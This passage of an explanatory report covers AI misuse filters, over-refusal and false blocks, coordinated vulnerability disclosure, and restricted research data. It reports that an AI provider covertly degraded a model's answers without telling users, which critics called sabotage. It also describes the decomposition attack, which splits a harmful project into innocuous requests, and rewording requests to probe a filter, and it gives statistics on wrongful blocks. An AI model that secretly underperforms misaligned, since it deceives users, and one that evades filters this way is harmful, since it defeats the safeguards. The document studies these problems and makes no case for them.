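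A filter can refuse more risky questions without refusing many more harmless ones. When the researchers repeated the test on four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky questions had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to harmless questions had barely changed. GPT-5.5's refusals of risky questions had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent, while Opus 4.8's had stayed the same. Providers can change a model's safeguards without renaming it, so a measured refusal rate may soon be out of date.

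Most models in the test answered every question on one theme in the most dangerous set. For safety, the researchers do not name the theme. It accounted for over 40 per cent of the risky questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused.

A person refused by one model can try another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and a group of six models answered 388. The researchers counted answers even if they were inaccurate or incomplete, so DeepSeek's score is not evidence that it could help someone make a weapon. But a strict filter on Claude evidently keeps little basic information from a person willing to switch models. The filter is more useful for withholding skills that the permissive models lack.

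### What a filter cannot know

The middle set in BioTIER consists of questions that a model should answer for some people and refuse for others. Wybitul argues that better filtering can't settle such cases. Engineers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but that would also take it away from honest researchers. They can train the model to consider the user's purpose, or add an external filter that does so, but both methods rely mostly on the user's account of that purpose. Stronger defences against jailbreaks don't help either, because a system can work as designed without verifying who is asking.

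Wybitul concludes that providers should refuse these requests by default and unlock them for users who can supply outside proof. If a provider already refuses a request, this can only make the service more useful, since users gain a way to unlock the answer. If the provider currently answers it, verification is a new burden, but one he thinks would be acceptable in pathogen biology. He estimates that even a crude system that demanded proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

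Fable 5's first months are a partial test of the argument. Anthropic removed about 85 per cent of the biology fallbacks with better rules and retraining, without checking anyone's identity. For most of the blocked requests, therefore, whether it was safe to answer did not depend on who was asking. A question about a blood test, for instance, is harmless from almost anyone. But the topics that remained blocked, such as virology, are largely those where the purpose matters, and Anthropic plans to open them through trusted access. Wybitul seems to be right about these topics, though they made up a small part of what the filters blocked at launch.

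Verification doesn't eliminate mistakes. Anthropic warns users approved under its *Cyber Verification Program* that filters may still block work their approval allows. Some activities, such as extortion, remain prohibited for everyone, so the system still has to distinguish a permitted test from a prohibited attack.

### Wrongly blocked work

Users were complaining about false blocks before Fable 5 appeared. In April 2026, around the release of Opus 4.7, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code filed more than 30 reports of blocks on apparently harmless material. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a refusal to process prompts in Russian and blocks on material for a cybersecurity lab. Work on the structure of biological molecules was also blocked. The system failed to recognise some users' existing approval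 for security work when they used the API. These reports can't establish an error rate, because many users never report problems and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions had none.

Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that approved users may still be blocked from legitimate work, and promises to reduce such blocks. It advises these users to check which organisation they are signed in to, since approval for one does not carry over to another. Being signed in to the wrong organisation might explain some of the failures through the API. Users can also appeal. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds that a block does not in itself mean that someone has broken the rules.

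After Fable 5's launch, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that the system had sent his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign use, so such blocks are mistakes by its own standard. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, also found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic said it could either release the model early with overly broad filters or hold it back for weeks or months to refine them. It said the broad biology filters let it offer the model to people in other fields, and that it accepted the false blocks because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

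Van de Meer had a similar experience with Opus 5.5 on 26 September 2026, when a notice interrupted his work in Claude Code. According to the notice, the safeguards had flagged his session, they sometimes flagged work unrelated to cybersecurity, and Opus 4.8 was answering instead. He had not intended anything offensive, and thinks the filter may have reacted to something the model had read. He had also triggered the filters several times while tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system.

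He still supports the restriction. When he finds an exposed camera or a weak server, he reports it to the owner, but he knows someone else could use the same knowledge to break in. He writes that he would have been more worried if Anthropic had no barrier like this. He applied for verification the same day.

### The safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 tells users when its cyber and biology filters have handed over a request. For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic also used safeguards that deliberately made Fable 5's answers less effective without telling users. They applied when the system detected work on building the most advanced language models, such as designing the computing systems that train them. Anthropic did not want to speed up rivals who might develop equally dangerous models with weaker protections.

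The company disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would still use its own best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

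Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was angry that Anthropic could weaken his tools without telling him. He objected much less to the visible filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called them frustrating but accepted that Anthropic had the power to use them.

The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that these requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cyber and biology requests already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguards.

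Anthropic first hid the safeguards because people can probe a visible filter by rewording a request until no notice appears. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one gives an attacker much less to learn from, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly, release it quickly and expect very few false positives. When the company made the safeguards visible, it warned that they might block more harmless requests.

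When a filter is hidden, however, the people affected by its mistakes don't know about them. A researcher flagged in error might take the weakened answer for the model's best, build on it and never think to appeal. With a notice, the same researcher can reword the question or use another model. Only 0.03 per cent of traffic was affected, but users could not tell whether that included their own answers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

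### Harmful work in harmless parts

Any filter that judges one answer at a time can also miss harmful projects, because they often include steps that look ordinary by themselves. Anthropic prohibits help with ransomware, for example, but ransomware has to find and encrypt files, as does backup software. Someone could ask for such parts separately and combine them later. Wybitul calls this a decomposition attack, and it is his main reason for worrying about under-refusals.

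A stricter rule for single answers does not solve the problem, because a filter that allows the parts gives away most of the whole, and one that blocks them also blocks people who write backup software. BioTIER's results can't be used to judge how well models handle this, because each of its questions stands alone.

Providers can look at longer stretches of activity instead. Anthropic's cyber filters assess whole conversations, and may take many turns to trigger. In a test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also announced in June that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. But if someone divides the work among several providers, each provider sees only part of it.

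Wybitul proposes requiring verification for access to the sensitive parts themselves. He sees a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls some ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the finished compounds. He concedes that this may fail where harmless work needs all of the parts. Access rules would then burden many legitimate users to stop a few others.

### The pause of November 2026

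In June, Anthropic made its imperfect filters very broad and released the model anyway. It had become more cautious by 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. For the public, this is a much blunter control than a content tier, because it withholds a new model's help with letters and spreadsheets as well as with exploits.

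## Sharing software flaws early with trusted companies

Software makers had to decide who should hear about a dangerous flaw, and when, long before AI companies began to restrict exploits. The maker has to know about the flaw to write a fix, and security companies that know can protect their customers sooner. But anyone who learns of the flaw could use it to break into computers, or tell someone who would. The usual compromise is to tell a small group in confidence, and the public once a fix is ready. This works only if the vetted members keep what they receive to themselves, as with a trusted-access programme for an AI model.

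### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in PHP, a programming language that some 70 per cent of websites use, including the hospital's. The researcher reports it privately to PHP's security team. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team announced 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, were duplicates or described problems it could not reproduce.

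If the flaw is real, an embargo begins while developers write a fix. In Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation says that few people directly install the source code the project publishes. Distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat turn the code into packages, and other companies build on those. PHP's developers may therefore send a serious fix to distributors in advance, so that they can all release it at the same hour. They may also warn firewall companies, which can block attacks on websites that have not yet updated.

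The developers then publish the fix and a notice describing the flaw. The hospital remains exposed until someone installs the fix on its server, which may happen a day or a year later.

Attackers can use this interval because a fix reveals the flaw. A skilled programmer can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. When Microsoft (2012) repaired a serious flaw in the Windows remote desktop feature, it expected someone to develop a working exploit within 30 days. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a fix into an exploit much faster, even without the program's source code.

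In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied records of attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor fixed a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. A fix therefore protects the people who install it but temporarily increases the danger to those who don't.

### The dispute over secrecy

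In the 1990s many researchers published flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq as soon as they found them, often with a working exploit. They complained that vendors ignored private reports or took months to act on them. Supporters of immediate publication, called full disclosure, argued that criminals might already know about a flaw and that customers had a right to protect themselves, for instance by switching off the vulnerable feature. They also thought public embarrassment made vendors act.

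In 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Several computer worms had just caused great damage by exploiting flaws that researchers had publicly described in detail. Culp argued that administrators can install a fix without knowing how to carry out the attack.

Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes when the fix appears. Vendors could block publication indefinitely by never producing a fix, so many researchers set a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or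 seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Since 2021 it has waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details of flaws that vendors fix on time, so that users can install the fix first.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) give the economic case for disclosure deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a vendor pays the whole cost of hurrying a fix but bears only part of the losses that attacks cause its customers, so it tends to take longer than is best for society. A shorter deadline makes the vendor hurry, but if the vendor misses it, customers face a public flaw with no fix. The best deadline depends on how strongly vendors respond to the threat of publication.

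Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that response in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* from the times at which vendors released fixes. Publishing a flaw made a vendor that had not yet fixed it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. This is good evidence that publicity speeds up fixes, but it does not show whether 45 days is better than 90.

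Project Zero's record is consistent with the idea that deadlines speed up fixes. Vendors fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws the team reported under its deadline from 2019 to 2021, and the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. Some of that improvement might have happened without a deadline, since vendors were already getting better at issuing updates.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

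Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about software flaws shortly before releasing its monthly fixes, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Members receive technical details and occasionally proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. An antivirus company in the programme can use this information to prepare a filter that recognises and blocks attacks on the flaw. A hospital that uses the company's software is then protected while its staff test the official fix.

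To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell security products or services that protect Microsoft's customers, and write its own filters instead of reusing another company's. Microsoft excludes companies that sell attack tools, even if the tools are for legitimate testing. Applicants must also disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties, such as a government, and show that they can keep Microsoft's data safe.

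Microsoft divides members into four tiers:

| Tier | Warning before the fixes | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that must report flaws to a government |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members that help to test Microsoft's guidance |

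Microsoft's published rules are inconsistent about how much notice new members get. Under one passage, they all start with six hours, but under another, those without a reporting duty start with 24. After each release, members must send Microsoft a report within about ten days on how useful the information was, and another at 30 days on the protections they built. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that fall short. The reports give Microsoft some evidence that members use the early warning to protect customers, and evidence of this kind is hard to get for most restrictions.

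### Leaks, proved and suspected

The clearest breach followed Microsoft's March 2012 fix for a flaw in Windows remote desktop. Two days after releasing the fix, Microsoft learned of public code that could crash unpatched computers and appeared to match what it had sent to members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own data packet in the code, according to Redmondmag's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (2012). He denied releasing it and suspected a leak from the programme.

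After an investigation, Microsoft announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement, and it expelled the company and tightened its controls. Microsoft did not publicly establish who at DPTech had passed on the code, or whether they meant to. The harm was probably limited, because the fix was already out and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a computer.

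The evidence of a leak is weaker for the attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, in early 2021. Microsoft sent proof-of-concept code to some members on 23 February and released fixes on 2 March. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak, partly because tools used in a wave of attacks from about 28 February resembled this code. Microsoft never publicly confirmed a leak. A leak in late February could help explain how attackers compromised so many organisations so quickly, but not the first attacks, in January.

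In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The main account of the timing is *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. It reports that Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaw three times between 24 June and 7 July, and that attacks began on 7 July. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups. Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* reports that Beijing denied involvement.

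The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had already demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, and others may have found the flaw independently. Microsoft's first fixes, on 8 July, were also incomplete, so later attackers could have learned from them.

Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked and then reduced what some members receive. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the limits apply in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments, which would include China. Members there now get a general written description and no proof-of-concept code. BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities* reports that a Microsoft spokesman told Bloomberg the description would go out at the same time as the fixes. However, Microsoft's current rules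 allow six hours' warning.

Microsoft had good reason to impose the new limits even if nobody had leaked MAPP information. The limits therefore don't confirm that Beijing was passing it to its hackers, though FDD thinks they appear to. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, China gives makers of network products 48 hours to report flaws in them to the government. If a MAPP member had to pass on the programme's information just as quickly, a five-day warning would leave Chinese officials about three days to use it before the fix, while a six-hour warning would leave almost none. But the shorter warning also gives honest Chinese security companies less time to protect their customers.

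### Break-ins and broken embargoes on Linux

Software flaws shared within a trusted group can leak even if every member is honest. For years the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux and similar operating systems discussed unpublished flaws on a private mailing list called vendor-sec. In March 2011 its moderator, Marcus Meissner, told members that an intruder had broken into the list's server and could have been reading their messages. After his announcement the intruder returned and wrecked the installation, and Meissner closed the list. It is not publicly known how many flaws the intruder learned about.

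The lists that replaced it encrypt each message for the individual members and allow an embargo of no more than 14 days, preferably less than seven. Short embargoes reduce what a thief can steal. A list that receives ten flaws a month holds about 60 secrets at any time if it keeps each one secret for six months, but only about five if it keeps each one secret for 14 days.

Some flaws take much longer to fix. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero warned Intel, AMD and Arm about weaknesses in modern processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown, that could let one program read another's secrets, such as passwords. Fixing them required changes to processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so the companies agreed to stay silent until 9 January 2018, well beyond Project Zero's usual 90 days.

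Linux developers had to make some of these changes in public. Outsiders noticed that the developers were hurriedly rewriting a basic part of the system without a convincing explanation, and began to guess why. The news site The Register reported the flaw on 2 January. Google and the other companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

The embargo had lasted seven months, long enough for large companies to prepare much of their defence, but many smaller cloud companies had received no warning. Intel later told Congress that before the news broke it had informed some large customers but not the US government's computer emergency team. Telling fewer organisations makes leaks less likely, but whoever chooses them also decides which others must start preparing late.

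### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 a much larger group tried to keep secret two flaws that AI had made easier to find and exploit. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take over a web server running PHP. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that developers had noticed signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. They knew of no way to exploit it and could not agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking other software. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

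The security firm Calif began examining PHP in July 2026 under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, which gives open source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). On 11 August Calif reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz found another line of attack two weeks later.

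PHP's developers finished the fix on 18 October, after changing 390 files. The release was due on 22 October, but the embargo broke down on 20 October, according to Daubois (2026), a member of the security team, in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. That day, a post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that they were real. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif itself mistakenly published a video of its working exploit. The team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October but could not publish immediately, because distributors were still packaging the fix.

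The Hacker News user later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes the user, who had heard about the flaws from a contact and did not know about any embargo. The user wanted to warn others who update PHP on a regular schedule.

Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open source software, published its fixed copies more than six hours before the agreed time. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out the defence given by its chief executive, Dan Lorenc. According to Lorenc, one of the original researchers had told Chainguard on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP. That night its staff used a basic prompt to ask a leading AI model to look for serious flaws in PHP, and found the same flaw. Lorenc concluded that attackers could do this too. He also says other companies in the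 circle had confirmed attacks using the flaw, which in his view allowed members to release early.

Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had seen only people probing servers and trying to exploit them. He also denied that Chainguard had consulted the PHP team. Close to 100 vendors were keeping to the embargo, and Chainguard's release let attackers study the fix while the other vendors were still waiting. Barnes agrees with Adermann and adds that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

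The evidence of attacks seems to favour Adermann's case. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts date from 17 October, but the foundation had identified no working exploit by the time of release. Lorenc's own experience is harder to dismiss. If an AI model can find the flaw from the product's name alone, a vague rumour may end an embargo as surely as a leaked document. This could also be a problem for Project Zero, which in July 2025 began a trial of publicly naming the affected product within about a week of telling the vendor about a flaw.

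Still, the embargo held for 70 days. In that time, PHP's developers wrote the fix, distributors prepared packages, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters. Many websites also went offline temporarily as a precaution. By 30 October, Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass break-ins had been "largely averted". We can't tell how much of this was due to the embargo and how much to the alarm that followed its collapse.

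Many servers may stay vulnerable for years. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a fix. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP's developers no longer update. In November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

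### The arithmetic of membership

The more members share a secret, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose that each of n members has a probability p of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep the secret is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance that one member leaks | 10 members | 50 members | 100 members | 200 members |
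|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not once the circle has 69 members. If better vetting cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, a circle of 200 is less likely to leak than a circle of 50 was at 1 per cent.

Shortening the embargo also lowers the chance of a leak. If a secret must be kept for t years and the risk is spread evenly over time, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). For 100 members, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, it is 63 per cent over a full year but about 4 per cent over 14 days, the limit on the Linux lists. It is less than 0.1 per cent over six hours, the warning that Microsoft gives its least trusted members.

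These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured p. PHP2Shell suggests that 1 per cent a year is too low for a very exciting secret. At that rate, the formula would give only an 18 per cent chance of a leak even if 100 vendors had all known about the flaws for the full 70 days. Most vendors joined later, yet the secret came out in several places within a day.

One reason is that leaks are not independent. Once a rumour appears, other members feel freer to talk, or think they must act quickly, as Chainguard did. A law that forces several companies to report flaws can also make them leak at the same time. If members usually leak together, a year with no leaks is more likely than the formula implies, but a leak is harder to contain.

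Members also differ in reliability, and a single careless company with a 50 per cent chance of leaking raises the risk for the whole group to at least 50 per cent, however reliable the others are. The formula also leaves out everyone who is not a member, such as the intruder on vendor-sec's server, the forum user with a talkative contact and anyone who rediscovers the flaw.

Finally, the formula doesn't measure how much harm a leak does. The code that leaked in 2012 appeared after the fix, but a leak five days before a fix could be disastrous. The benefit of admitting a company also varies, so a hundredth company may be worth the added risk if it protects ten thousand hospitals, but not if it has few customers.

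### Can the same rules work for AI?

AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about secrecy from software security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Critics answered with security researchers' arguments for openness, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments depend on features of software that AI often lacks.

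One way to judge a publication is to compare how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain when the publication leads to an effective fix that they can deliver cheaply to everyone at risk.

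Software usually does well by this standard. Developers can often write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret withholds less from them.

Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields than in software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and owners could prevent this only by giving up master keys. Locksmiths thought him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publication was normal. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

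Shevlane and Dafoe think that many harmful uses of AI resemble the master-key problem, because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case they describe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful and deeply ingrained habit that no company can remove with a software update. Telling people to distrust what they hear or read may just make them distrust true information as well.

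A common reply is that AI can also detect AI, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this sometimes works. Researchers built Grover, a model that generates false news articles, partly to help detect them. But attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and checking every telephone call for artificial voices would require mass surveillance and would flag many real people by mistake.

Shevlane and Dafoe defend restraint against the objection that capable attackers will make the same discovery themselves. They argue that a foreign government might, but many less capable attackers would not. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same research, since every team could say this. A researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

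They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. They don't consider the other benefits of open science, which might still justify publication, and they acknowledge that different types of AI research may need different rules.

The older rules fit AI-written exploits fairly well. If Fable 5 finds a flaw in the hospital's server, the software's maker can fix it, so a short embargo gives the maker time to do so and can end when the fix is released. But PHP2Shell makes Shevlane and Dafoe's view of software look too hopeful. After two years of indecision, the fix took ten weeks of urgent work, and perhaps half of the vulnerable systems will never get it.

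Biological risks are much harder to handle this way, because no developer can patch the human immune system. Toner's adaptation buffer partly addresses this, since society can prepare in other ways, but that may take years. One of the students who copied GPT-2 complained that OpenAI was withholding it for several months, when software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. But if defences against AI misuse take longer to build than a software patch, that is a reason for longer delays, provided anyone can keep the secret that long.

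## Restricted release of research data and model weights

An embargo on a software flaw usually ends within weeks or months, when the fix comes out. Research institutions may need to restrict material for much longer, because no fix exists for a leaked genome. How long the restriction works depends heavily on the kind of access that approved researchers get. A researcher with a copy of the data can lose it or pass it on years later. Researchers have fewer chances to leak the data if they must analyse it on the institution's computers, and fewer still if they can only send questions and read the answers. AI companies face the same choice when they decide whether to hand over a model's weights.

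### Genetic data and pooled statistics

Researchers look for genes that contribute to a disease by comparing the DNA of people with and without it at hundreds of thousands of points where human DNA commonly varies. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened a central store for data from such studies, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Researchers had to apply for the records of individual participants, but anyone could download pooled statistics, such as how common a genetic variant was among a thousand patients, because averages seemed to reveal nothing about any individual patient.

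In August 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed in the journal *PLoS Genetics* that this was wrong. Someone who already has a person's genetic profile can use pooled statistics to work out whether that person was in the group. If everyone in the group had a particular disease, this also reveals the person's diagnosis. For each variant, the method calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the variant's frequency in the person's own DNA (0, ½ or 1), P is its frequency in the general population, and M is its frequency in the group. D is positive when the person resembles the group more than the population. One variant provides almost no information, so the method averages D over very many variants.

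Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the population and the person has two copies, so that Y is 1. The person's presence in a group of 1,000 raises the group's expected frequency from 0.5 to 0.5005. Chance typically moves that frequency by about 0.011, or 22 times as much, but chance errors tend to cancel out across many variants. Over 50,000 independent variants of this kind, the typical error in the average is 0.011 ÷ √50,000, or about 0.00005, a tenth of the shift the person causes. The method works less well in practice because real variants are partly linked and population frequencies are uncertain. Even so, Homer's team could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the DNA in a mixture.

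Around the time the paper appeared, NIH took the pooled statistics off the public part of dbGaP and made researchers apply for them. It could not restrict copies that people had already downloaded. The danger was limited, because an attacker needs the target's genetic profile, which already reveals a lot about the target's health. Homer's method still worked in November 2018, but NIH decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk and made the pooled results of most studies public again. Institutions can still keep results restricted for sensitive groups, such as small isolated communities.

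Records of individuals have stayed restricted, and committees of NIH staff decide who gets them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, a group of legal, biosecurity and AI researchers, describes the drawbacks. Committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. In April 2025 NIH also began to restrict access by country, barring institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled data. The rule is quick to apply, but it shuts out honest researchers in those countries and does not retrieve copies already held there.

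### Bringing researchers to the data

In a secure research environment, researchers log in to isolated computers that hold the data, run their code there using only approved software, and take away only the results. A person or a program checks the results before they leave, and should block a table with one row per patient but may allow a table of averages. OpenSAFELY, which analyses English patient records, works this way. Bloomfield and colleagues add that some environments keep a public log of every analysis run on the real data.

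Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a set of principles under which the institution vets the people, approves their projects, removes identifying details from the data, secures the setting and checks the outputs. A June 2026 report by the oversight committee of UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, shows what can happen when outputs are not checked.

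From 2012 the charity let approved researchers download data without names, addresses or other direct identifiers. They signed contracts to keep the data secure and delete it when their projects ended. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had received copies. The charity then required nearly all researchers to use its online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers still had to export their results to publish them, and nobody checked whether a results file contained participants' records.

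On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned the charity that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, one of them covering all 500,000 people. For two of the listings, Chinese hospitals reported that someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account and exported data. Investigators traced parts of the third listing to two separate hospital projects and have not explained how the parts were combined. The charity had no good way to verify what the hospitals reported. Alibaba removed the listings, and the charity believes that nobody bought the data.

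The charity was already paying a company to search the internet for its data, but none of its monitoring had found the listings. An independent expert who advised the committee thought the charity might never have learned of them without the tip-off.

On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone until it could check outputs. The closure stopped running analyses, and researchers worried about missing thesis deadlines. The charity at first expected to reopen the platform in early May. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in stages, with fuller checks on researchers and their institutions.

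The charity had known about the gap before the listings appeared. It had estimated that checking outputs by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was commissioning an automated system for 2027. The committee expects output checks to prevent a repeat of the April exports, but the checks won't retrieve the copies that researchers downloaded in earlier years. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their data after their contracts ended. Researchers have also exposed data by accident, most often by publishing participants' data alongside their analysis code on sites such as GitHub.

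It is hard to say how much harm the exposed data could do. UK Biobank knows of no case in which an outsider has identified a participant without that participant's help. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), by a British campaign group for medical privacy, argues that removing names protects people only from strangers. Someone who knows a few facts about a participant could find the matching record and read the rest. The committee accepted that there is little hard evidence on this risk, and recommended new research that takes the latest AI models into account. Participants seem to have been fairly forgiving. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

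Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the affair that institutions should keep overseeing researchers after approving them. The two cases of borrowed accounts support this.

### Withholding part of a paper

Scientific findings are harder to confine to a secure computer, because a reader can remember and repeat them. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

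In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government hoped to send the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The journals were willing to consider the cuts but wanted a reliable way for those readers to get the missing details.

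Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the papers only with approved readers. Governments would have had to agree on who could read the papers and who would hold them. American export law made this harder, because openly published research is largely exempt from it, while a restricted manuscript might need a licence to go to a foreign laboratory. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay, partly because governments could not create a restricted system quickly. Supporters of publication also argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses.

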